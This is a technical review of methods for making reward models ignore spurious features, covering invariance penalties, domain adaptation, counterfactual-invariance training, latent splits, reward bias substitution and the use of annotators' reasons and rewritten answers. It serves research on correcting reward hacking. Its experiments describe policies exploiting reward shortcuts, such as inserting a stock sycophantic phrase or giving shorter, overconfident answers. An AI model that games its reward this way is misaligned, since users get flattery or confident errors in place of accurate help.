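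The principle does apply within a single task, where the true reward is fixed. A developer could collect each task's comparisons under several conditions, for example with different cameras, annotators or suppliers of boxes. If $r_i$ is the reward model adapted to task $i$ and $\mathcal{E}_i$ is the set of environments within that task, meta-training could minimise

$$\sum_i\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_i}\left[R^{i,e}(r_i)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dk}R^{i,e}(k\,r_i)\Big|_{k=1}\right)^2\right].$$

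Two users could then have opposite weights on length without a penalty, but redness would be penalized if its correlation with size varied within a task. This requires more varied data than most multi-task datasets contain, and each task would need more environments than unstable features.

The principle can also apply when tasks share only part of their reward. If all users want accurate answers but disagree about length, invariance across users can identify accuracy as the shared part. The model would then have to learn each user's length preference separately. A spurious feature that correlates with reward in the same way for every user would still be included in the shared part.

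### Different experts as environments

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from demonstrations rather than comparisons. Each expert's demonstrations form one environment. The paper assumes that the experts have individual preferences but all perform the task well, so part of the reward must be common to all of them, and the method relies on that part.

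They add Arjovsky and colleagues' penalty to the training loss. In the simplest version of their method, the reward is a weighted sum of features $\varphi$, and the penalty for expert $e$ becomes

$$\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varphi]\,\big\rVert^2,$$

the squared difference between the expert's average features and those of the behaviour that the learned reward produces. Suppose one feature counts steps along the left wall, and two experts average 8 and 2. The best compromise is 5, which still leaves a penalty of $9+9=18$. A feature that measures progress towards the goal might have the same average for both experts, and then it could have no penalty. Training therefore pushes the network that computes the features towards those on which the experts agree.

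The researchers first tested the invariance penalty on a small grid where the goal was to reach the opposite corner. Three groups of experts took different routes, and some groups supplied far more demonstrations than others. The learned reward fitted the demonstrated routes too closely without the penalty, but reflected all the routes when the penalty was added. In another grid, five groups of experts all moved to the right, and only training with the penalty recovered a reward that rose steadily in that direction. The researchers judged these results by looking at maps of the learned rewards.

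They then learned rewards for five simulated walking and running robots, changed the robots' physics and trained new policies from scratch on those rewards. The table gives the average true reward for one of three algorithms after they changed the robots' body mass. The smoothness penalty, a standard method, limits how quickly the reward can change with its input and does not use information about which expert supplied a demonstration.

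| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and robot. But the results varied a lot between runs, and on the hopper and half-cheetah the smoothness penalty did about as well. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty separately for each robot. They tried four strengths for the invariance penalty, which was their own method, and only two for the smoothness penalty. This would tend to favour the invariance penalty.

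The demonstrations for these robots came from trained policies with random noise added to some of their actions. Noise rather than differing preferences made the demonstrations vary, so only the grid experiments tested the method on experts who wanted different things. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty strength depends heavily on the data and that they have no automatic way to choose it.

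### Making two domains look alike

Another approach uses unlabelled data from the new task. DIAL, introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trains on labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain. It adds two small output layers to a language model. One is trained on the source comparisons to predict the reward. The other, called the critic, is trained to give source and target texts different scores. Training also adjusts the language model's internal representations to shrink the difference between the critic's scores, so that the reward layer receives similar representations of texts from both domains.

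The researchers tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter language model on four kinds of transfer. The first was from preferences about Reddit answers in English to machine translations in Korean, Thai and Chinese, and the second was from formally rewritten Reddit posts to the originals. The third was from ten labelled safety comparisons to a large unlabelled set of the same kind, and the fourth was from short pieces of argument to full student essays. The last column of the table shows results for models trained on labels from the target data.

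| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to other languages, accuracy | 62.1% | 66.1% | 66% |
| Formal to informal posts, accuracy | 67.1% | 70.3% | 73% |
| Ten examples to full dataset, accuracy | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Short arguments to essays, rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL nearly closed the gap for languages but closed little of it for essays. On essays, a simpler method that also trained the model to reproduce the preferred source responses did equally well. The researchers also tested repeatedly adapting a reward model to a policy's latest responses during reinforcement learning. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

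The odd-one-out test deliberately included a spurious feature. Each question listed four foods from one category and one from another, and the right answer was the food that didn't belong. If every training question has four fruits, a model can succeed by choosing whatever isn't a fruit. That rule fails when the four matching foods are sauces. DIAL did better than training with source labels only on all 20 pairs of source and target categories, with an average accuracy of 55.9% compared with 31.8%. Guessing would score 20%.

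The difficulty varied widely between pairs. A model trained on fruits scored 9% on snacks, worse than guessing, but 65% on vegetables. Perhaps the language model represents fruits and vegetables similarly, so a rule against fruits also rejects vegetables. Even with DIAL, the average model got 44% of the questions wrong, although it had seen unlabelled questions from the target category.

DIAL makes the features' distribution the same in both domains, whereas the method Arjovsky and colleagues describe makes the features' relation to the label the same. They warn that matching distributions can enforce the wrong invariance, because a causal feature may be distributed differently in different domains. For example, if a new storeroom had mostly large boxes, matching distributions would push the model away from using size.

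The paper also proves a bound on the error in the target domain. Let $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ be the average probabilities that the reward model gives to the wrong response in the source and target. Let $K$ be the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between two responses, and $W_1$ the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum cost of turning one distribution into the other. Then

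$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T),$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the distributions of prompts and responses in the two domains.

Suppose the large box is always red in the source and always blue in the target, and the small box has the other colour. Let a change of colour count as a distance of 1. A reward model that gives red boxes a reward of 1 and blue boxes a reward of 0 has an error of 0.27 in the source. Every box has to change colour to turn one domain into the other, so $W_1=1$ and the bound is $0.27+0.5=0.77$. The actual error in the target is 0.73.

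However, training can't change the distance between the boxes themselves. DIAL reduces the distance between the model's representations of them. A representation that keeps only colour makes this distance zero, because half the boxes in each domain are red. The bound for these representations would be 0.27, but the error would still be 0.73. The critic could not distinguish the domains, and the reward layer would fit the source well. The paper acknowledges a similar case, in which DIAL aligns fruits with vegetables and still learns to reward whatever isn't a fruit. It suggests using more varied target data.

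The proof also assumes that both domains have the same true reward. Suppose the source user wants long answers and the target user wants short ones, but both see the same texts. The distance between the domains is then zero even without any training, and the bound implies that the reward model will work equally well for both users, although it will be wrong about what the target user wants. DIAL could not detect this from its target data, which have no labels.

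### Invariance to named shortcuts

A method does not need environments if the developer already knows which features are likely to be spurious. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) measure features such as length, variety of vocabulary, tone and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and train a reward model to depend on them less. Their method, PRISM, is unrelated to the dataset of the same name.

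Their theory starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are. An invariant kernel averages over every way of changing a shortcut, such as lengthening a response or altering its tone, so its value stays the same when someone makes such a change. This average is too expensive to compute, so the training loss uses a simpler kernel based on measured shortcut features $\phi_j$:

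$$K=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi_j(y^+)-\phi_j(y^-)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how large a difference in feature $j$ has to be to matter. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho_j^2,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and shortcut $j$ in the current batch.

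The kernel is close to 1 when two responses are similar in length, tone and other shortcut features, and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it makes the model learn more from pairs where shortcuts cannot explain the preference. However, this kernel is not invariant in the original sense, because lengthening one response changes its value. Its effect is also small, because Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1. At that value, if the reward gap is 1 and the two responses have identical shortcut features, the training signal rises only from 0.27 to 0.29. The other term acts more directly, by penalising any correlation between the reward and a shortcut.

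With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the method scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the best rival tested. On RM-Bench, which uses subtle differences in content and style, it scored 71.0, and the best rival scored 70.1. The paper gives no error bars, and the rivals on RM-Bench had trained on different data, so the method may not be the reason for these small leads. On RM-Bench's hardest level it scored 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, and five of the twelve rivals did better. However, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated strongly with length. The researchers also report that policies trained with its rewards had higher win rates.

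Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on knowing the shortcuts in advance. It also cannot determine whether a listed feature is spurious. Their list includes creativity and helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4o, and people often want both. In a reward model for individual users, the same penalty would make it harder for the model to learn that someone prefers short answers.

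## Methods that separate causal from non-causal features inside the model

Ye and colleagues' penalty acts mainly on the final reward. Other methods act earlier, on the internal state $h$ that a language model computes from a prompt and a response. They divide this state into a part $z_c$ that should determine the reward and a part $z_n$ that should not. The layer that produces the score receives only $z_c$:

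$$h\rightarrow(z_c,z_n),\qquad r(x,y)=g(z_c).$$

In the storeroom example, $z_c$ would contain the box's size and $z_n$ its colour. A layer that never receives the colour can't reward redness, no matter how well redness predicts the labels.

The comparisons don't determine which features belong in which part, so each method needs another way to decide. The decision is hard to undo. If a new user cares about something in $z_n$, that user's comparisons can't give it any weight, because the reward layer doesn't receive it. MetaCRL, the method for image classifiers, is less rigid because it sets new weights for its factors in each task.

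### Counterfactual invariance

*Beyond Reward Hacking* asks the developer to name the spurious feature. Let $T$ be a prompt and response, $Z$ the named feature, and $T(z)$ what the prompt and response would have been if the feature had the value $z$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$r(T(z))=r(T(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

For length, this means that an answer would keep its reward if it became longer or shorter and nothing else about it changed. Checking this directly would require rewritten versions of each answer. The method therefore enforces a weaker condition, which is that rewards have the same distribution at every value of $Z$. Developers sort the responses into bins, for example by length, and training minimises

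$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest squared difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, across a class of functions. It can therefore detect a difference in spread as well as in the average. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, the method doesn't need data from several environments.

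A model can satisfy this condition without being counterfactually invariant, as the paper acknowledges. A correct model can also violate it. Suppose each comparison has a red box and a blue one, and the red box is larger 90% of the time. A model that gives large boxes a reward of 1 and small boxes 0 gives red boxes an average reward of 0.9 and blue boxes 0.1, so it incurs a penalty. Equalizing the two distributions would require giving large red boxes and small blue ones the same score. The paper's causal graph excludes this case by assuming that whatever $Z$ does not affect is also statistically independent of $Z$. That assumption fails if, for example, a manufacturer paints most large boxes red.

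The paper's second, conditional version of the method compares the bins separately among preferred and rejected responses. All the preferred boxes are large, so the size model is not penalised, while a model that rewards redness is. But if every large box were red, each group would contain only one colour, and the penalty could not compare colours within either group.

The researchers tested both versions with Llama 3 models of 8 billion parameters. For sycophancy, they used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but sounds unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. After training a policy, they drew 50 responses to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions. This fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the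 conditional one. Because the user's suggestion was correct, the test measured how often the policy used a stock phrase and could not show whether it agreed with mistakes less often.

For length, policies trained with either penalty had better win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a direct length penalty. Stronger MMD penalties also made the reward model rank shorter responses higher.

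For the third test, the researchers filtered three datasets of reviews so that every positive review was linked to one concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, and trained models to classify the reviews as positive or negative. A bias score near zero means that mentioning the concept has little effect on the prediction. The table shows the average size of the bias and the average accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, across three concepts per dataset.

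| Reviews | Ordinary: bias, accuracy | Conditional: bias, accuracy | Unconditional: bias, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9, 70.1% | 0.6, 98.6% | 3.8, 97.7% |
| IMDB | 18.2, 73.9% | 6.2, 57.6% | 11.7, 88.0% |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9, 67.0% | 1.8, 82.4% | 2.3, 65.3% |

Both penalties reduced the average bias on every dataset, but neither reliably improved accuracy. On IMDB, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy by 16 points. Lamparth and colleagues point out that some of the ordinary model's accuracies were below 50%, so a failed training run could explain part of these differences.

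Only the demographic test used test data from a different source than the training data. The researchers selected 35,567 examples that mentioned demographic groups from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and trained on 90% of them. They tested the policies on Discrim-eval, which asks about decisions such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of gender, race and age was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

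This suggests that invariance to a named feature can carry over to new questions, but the researchers wanted the model to ignore demographics in both datasets. The split would be wrong for a task where the feature matters. For example, a user's age shouldn't affect how politely a chatbot answers, but it may affect the right dose of a medicine.

### A split without a named bias

Developers can't anticipate every bias, so Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to work without a list. A small network turns $h$ into two sets of random variables, $z_c$ and $z_n$, and a linear layer computes the reward from $z_c$. The network and this layer minimise

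$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\mathrm{KL}_c+\lambda_2\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda_3\mathrm{KL}_n-\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. $\mathrm{KL}_c$ limits how much information $z_c$ can hold, which favours removing whatever doesn't help predict preferences. The squared term penalises errors in reconstructing $h$ from $z_c$ and $z_n$ together, so information removed from $z_c$ has to go into $z_n$. $\mathrm{KL}_n$ limits the information in $z_n$.

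The last term involves an adversary, an extra layer trained to predict preferences from $z_n$ by minimizing a loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. The network that produces $z_n$ is trained to maximize the same loss, which removes information about preferences from $z_n$.

This objective separates predictive features from unpredictive ones, but a spurious feature is predictive by definition. If $z_n$ contained the colour of the boxes, the adversary could use it to predict the annotator's choice, so training would push colour out of $z_n$. Reconstruction still requires the colour, so training tends to move it into $z_c$, where the reward layer can use it.

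CausalRM did better in one experiment than this argument suggests. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was therefore the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both preferred and rejected responses. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. If the phrases were added independently, a model that always followed the phrase when only one response had it would score about 62%, so the ordinary model seems to have relied on it heavily. CausalRM lost only 1.7 points and scored 70.6%.

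InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but has no $z_n$, lost 4.0 points. The limit on information may therefore account for much of the improvement. It isn't clear why that limit would discard such a simple and useful cue, so it's hard to predict which other cues CausalRM would ignore.

To examine how reward varied with length, Yang and colleagues also grouped the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the reward in each group. The averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03 for CausalRM. For the other reward models, they varied much more and tended to fall as solutions got longer. But the test compared different solutions instead of changing the length of the same one, so the groups differed in more than length. Longer solutions may, for example, belong to harder problems. The standard deviation also depends on the scale of a model's rewards.

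For a more general test, the researchers trained reward models on mathematics or dialogue and applied them, without adaptation, to other datasets of the same kind. The table gives average accuracy. GoalRM, another earlier method, learns representations that distinguish preferred from rejected responses.

| Reward model | Maths, same source | Maths, other datasets | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, other datasets |
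|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% |

CausalRM's lead over the ordinary model grew slightly on the new datasets, from 2.2 to 2.6 points in mathematics and from 1.7 to 2.6 in dialogue. The new mathematics problems were easier for every model, so they were not a demanding test. In dialogue, most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.2%. On SHP, another new dataset, CausalRM did no better than the ordinary model.

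Policies trained with CausalRM also performed better. On the new mathematics datasets, the CausalRM policy gave the correct final answer 89.6% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 88.5% for the one trained with GoalRM. On the new dialogue datasets, an AI judge compared the CausalRM policy's responses with those of the ordinary reward model's policy. It preferred the CausalRM policy's in 51.3% of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's policy's in 16.1%.

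CausalRM has been tested more broadly on data from other sources than any other method in this section. But the new datasets mostly reward the same qualities as the old ones, such as correctness and helpfulness. None of the tests covers a feature that people wanted in training but that is irrelevant in the new task. CausalRM learns its split from the training labels, so nothing in training would move such a feature out of $z_c$.

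### When the data determine the bias-free features

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ask when a model is guaranteed to separate causal from non-causal features correctly. They assume that hidden features $Z$ generate each text. A group of features is identifiable if any model that fits the data perfectly must recover the same information about that group. Models may express this information differently, just as the same length can be written in inches or centimetres.

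In their first setting, the developer can measure a surrogate $S$ for the bias, such as response length. The bias-free features are those that are statistically independent of $S$. Ng and colleagues prove that they are identifiable under three conditions:

- The text preserves all the information in the hidden features.
- The model reproduces the joint distribution of texts and surrogate values exactly.
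- The surrogate has a rich enough effect on the other features. For any set of feature values that the bias-free features alone can't define, the probability must differ between at least two values of $S$.

Two values of the surrogate can be enough, a much weaker requirement than in the earlier theorem this result builds on. The hidden features may also influence one another.

However, this definition of "bias-free" has the same weakness as the unconditional penalty in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. If most large boxes are red, size is not independent of colour, so size counts as spurious under the theorem. The model would then correctly recover the features unrelated to colour, but these would not include size, the feature the annotator cares about.

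The second setting needs no named bias and is closer to meta-training. It treats each of $K$ labellers as a task. Labeller $k$ has the reward

$$R_k=w_k^{\top}Z_{A_k}+\varepsilon_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the set of features that this person's reward depends on, $w_k$ contains the weights and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The bias-free features are identifiable if every labeller's reward depends on all of them and no spurious feature affects every labeller's reward. The features and the labellers' weights also have to vary enough, and the rewards must be linear.

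Suppose one user's reward depends on accuracy and length, another's on accuracy and warmth, and a third's on accuracy and bullet points. The model keeps only accuracy, because it is the only feature common to all three. If all three users also favoured a confident tone, the model would keep that too. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not distinguish such a feature from a causal one. Redness was kept for the same reason when large boxes were red in every training storeroom.

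The result suits a developer who wants to find values that everyone shares, a goal Ng and colleagues mention. It suits a personalised reward model less well. The split discards length and warmth because not everyone cares about them, but a new user may.

The experiments cover only the setting with a named bias. The researchers trained a network to encode each text, reconstruct it and keep one part of the code independent of the surrogate. They then fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to that part. On artificial data with known hidden features, the recovered and true features predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

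They also repeated the tests of sycophantic phrases and review concepts, changing how strongly the phrase or concept correlated with the correct answer in the test data. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across these changes.

| Reward model | Sycophantic phrase | Review concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues | 63% | 60% |
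| Random rewards | 49% | 49% |

The split explains only part of the improvement. On review concepts, the lowest accuracy was 31% for the ordinary model, 55% for a reward model trained on both parts of the code, and 60% for one trained on the bias-free part alone, so most of the gain came from the new encoding. The split had a clearer effect on the average bias score, which was 0.42 with both parts and 0.15 with the bias-free part alone. These tests changed a correlation within one task, and none applied the split to a new task.

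### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues point out that spurious features often correlate with one another and with quality. Even if a method removes the feature it targets from the reward, the policy may move towards another that still earns reward. They call this reward bias substitution.

In the main experiment, a length penalty made a language model overconfident. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was trained on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. These problems did not appear without the penalty.

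A likely explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. It's harder to say how much of the fall in accuracy came from substitution, because short answers may also give the model less room to work out the facts. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

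The mathematical argument explains why a fixed test set can miss it too. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, while people care only about quality. The developer removes length. In the test set, the three features vary independently. In responses from the original language model, they follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If training maximises reward with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, removing length changes the policy's average value of feature $j$ by

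$$-\frac{\Sigma_{j,\text{length}}}{\lambda}.$$

The table applies this formula to four language models, with $\lambda=1$ and every feature's variance equal to 1. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, with more of another bias |
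| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the language model. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same, so any test score is the same too. In the last row, longer answers tend to be better, so a policy that stops optimizing for length also loses quality.

Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem when they re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The correlation within prompts matters more because a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues' length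 test also averages over many problems, so it could hide the same pattern.

The demographic results in *Beyond Reward Hacking* may contain a small example of substitution. On questions that conveyed demographics indirectly, the conditional penalty reduced the effect of age from 0.261 to 0.060, but the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, so the rise could be due to chance.

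In a survey of 30 works on correcting reward biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting. Twelve, including *Beyond Reward Hacking*, improved a policy but did not measure enough of the features they hadn't targeted. The survey lists Ng and colleagues' method as undetermined because their evidence does not show how it would affect a policy, and adds that preference data can't confirm the causal structure their theorem assumes. The survey does not include CausalRM, which targets no single named feature, but Yang and colleagues' tests of length and the added phrase measured reward scores rather than what the policy wrote.

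### Ways to detect or avoid substitution

Lamparth and colleagues recommend training policies with the original and corrected reward models and comparing the policies' responses. Developers should measure the true reward and track features they did not target, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the comparison with language models from at least two families, since the outcome can depend on the starting model.

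The paper proves that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which follows almost directly from how it defines the outcomes. The practical difficulty is measuring the true reward, which developers usually lack when they train a reward model. They can use questions with known answers instead, but only for some kinds of quality. A test set of the original language model's own responses can also be sufficient. Evaluators can reweight those responses to estimate what the optimised policy would do, although this is unreliable if the policy favours responses that the original model rarely produced.

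If the corrected policy is worse, developers can try removing only part of the feature's influence. If some partial correction improves the true reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably reflected something people wanted. Correcting several biases together leaves the policy fewer features to shift to, but Lamparth and colleagues say that a good result then rules out substitution only among the measured features.

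A reward model can also keep the separated feature and learn when to use it. Lamparth and colleagues describe a method called ALBM, which gives a reward model separate outputs for length and for the rest of its judgment. The model learns to infer from each prompt how much weight to give length. In one test, based on a single training run, GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers 37% of the time and an ordinary policy's 28% of the time. The resulting policy's answers were also shorter, averaging 228 tokens instead of 261. This approach could help when the prompt identifies the task, such as writing a summary or a story. If two users send the same prompt but want answers of different lengths, the model would still need comparisons from each user to choose the weight.

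## Methods that ask for reasons, altered pairs or better-chosen comparisons

No training method can determine from the red-box comparisons alone whether size or redness matters. A penalty or an internal split can make training favour one of them, but that choice comes from the designer's assumptions, and the data could not show that it was wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar encountered this limit with their helpfulness and harmlessness data. They also trained a design against an adversary, which was trained to predict from the shared text representation which objective the annotator was judging, so that the representation would drop information about the kind of prompt. This design did best on the unfamiliar combinations when the data contained some overlap, but without overlap it failed like the others.

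The alternative is to add information. Annotators can explain their choices, developers can alter one item in a pair so that fewer features differ, and data collectors can choose comparisons that separate the features.

### Reasons for a preference

Hwang and colleagues built ReCouPLe, which trains a reward model on comparisons that include the annotator's reasons. For example, an annotator who picks the clip with the large red box might add "because the box is larger".

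A frozen language model turns the task description, such as "pick up the larger cube", into a list of numbers $\theta$, and turns the reason into another list $\psi$. A trainable network turns the robot's trajectory $\tau$ into a third list, $\phi(\tau)$. The reward is $r(\tau)=\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. ReCouPLe then splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

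$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel=\phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp=\phi_\perp^\top\theta$.

Suppose each list has two entries, with $\psi=(1,0)$ for the reason and $\theta=(1,1)$ for the task. The network gives $(2,3)$ for the clip with the large red box and $(1,1)$ for the clip with the small blue one, so the rewards are 5 and 2. The reason accounts for 1 of the gap of 3, and the remainder accounts for 2. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses only the total gap, so any other split would fit the preference equally well.

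ReCouPLe trains the network with three losses:

- The first applies the Bradley-Terry model to $r_\parallel$ alone. The gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, and training widens it.
- The second stops the remainder from explaining the choice. In the equality variant it is the squared gap in $r_\perp$, which is 4 here. The inequality variant lets the remainder differ but wants the reason's gap to be larger. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(1-2)\approx1.31$, plus the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.
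- The third limits the share of the total reward that $r_\parallel$ can take up, so that the remainder can still carry general information about the task.

The equality variant suits data in which one reason explains every choice, while the inequality variant suits data in which the two clips also differ in other ways that matter. After training, the model needs only a task description to score a trajectory, so it can be used on a new task without new comparisons or reasons.

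### Tests with swapped colours

Hwang and colleagues first used tasks where a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. The reason given was always that the cube is larger. (One sentence in their paper calls colour the causal feature, but the labels followed size.) The table gives accuracy on the picking task after they swapped the colours. The second row shows results for a simpler method that uses the reason as an extra label, without splitting the reward.

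| Reward model | State, two tasks | State, four tasks | Images, two tasks | Images, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60% | 71% | 17% | 53% |
| Reason as an extra label | 62% | 70% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 82% | 77% | 71% | 96% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 63% | 60% | 43% | 96% |

When the models received the state of the scene, using the reason as an extra label hardly helped. Most of ReCouPLe's advantage came from the loss that keeps the remainder neutral. Without it, average accuracy on the two swapped tasks fell from 87% to 73%. The equality variant did worse than the model without reasons on a pulling task in the four-task version, scoring 86% against 91%.

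Adding tasks also helped the model without reasons, because the larger cube was red in half of the tasks and blue in the other half. These opposite colours may also be essential to ReCouPLe. The language model that encodes the reason receives no information about the cubes, so only the accompanying trajectories connect the phrase "the cube is larger" to size. If the larger cube were red in every training task, the network could represent redness in the direction of the reason and satisfy all three losses. With opposite colours, the phrase accompanies a red cube in one task and a blue cube in another, and size is the simplest feature that fits both.

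Hwang and colleagues kept this arrangement in a harder test using floor colour. In a pushing task, the preferred clips had a blue floor and the others a grey one, and a second task reversed the colours. After the colours were swapped, accuracy on the pushing task was 37% without reasons, 71% with the equality variant and 79% with the inequality variant. The inequality variant probably did better here because each task had four or five different reasons. None of their tests covers a spurious feature that correlates with preferences in the same way in every training task, which is when meta-training is most likely to preserve it.

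### A new task, and the price of reasons

In the new-task test, the robot that had trained with walls had to pick up and place an object without a wall. The model without reasons ranked 54.7% of pairs correctly, the equality variant 66.3% and the inequality variant 62.7%. Using the reason as an extra label gave 55.3%. The test set had only 100 comparisons, so the equality variant ranked about 12 more pairs correctly than the model without reasons. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often at the new task, by up to a factor of two.

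A program wrote the reasons for this test. The simulator's reward is a sum of components, such as gripping and lifting, and the program calculated how much higher each component was for the preferred clip. It then picked one component at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of that difference. With only two components, if lifting was higher by 2 and gripping by 1, the program would give lifting as the reason 73% of the time. These reasons are far more reliable than human ones would be, because people may give a vague reason or a plausible one that had little to do with their choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive, and that they tested only in simulation.

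Collecting reasons may be manageable, since not every comparison needs one. In the two-task test with state inputs, the equality variant still reached 78% on the picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. With 200 comparisons per task, all with reasons, it reached 73%, slightly better than the 69% that the model without reasons reached with 2,000. Varying the wording of the reason did not reduce accuracy, which rose from 82% with one phrasing to 87% with 16.

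A reason can carry more information than a comparison. The tasks with walls and their variants used 15 different sentences as reasons, so a reason could supply up to $\log_2 15\approx3.9$ bits, while a comparison supplies at most one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend collecting reasons, partly because they can reveal what a user is trying to achieve. If a doctor writes that an answer was better because it gave the exact dosage, a developer has some evidence that the doctor didn't prefer it for its jargon.

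### Answers rewritten by a language model

Developers can also create new comparisons without asking annotators anything. In Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, a language model lists the qualities that should determine the reward, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. If the rewrite adds a factual error, for example, the original answer gets the "preferred" label. Training on these pairs makes the reward model more sensitive to each quality separately.

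Rewriting an answer usually changes other features too. A clearer version may also be longer, so the new pair could teach the reward model to favour length. Crome therefore places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the difference in length should not matter. Crome does the same with pairs from the original data. The target probability for a tie is 0.5, which in the Bradley-Terry model means equal rewards. Crome then keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

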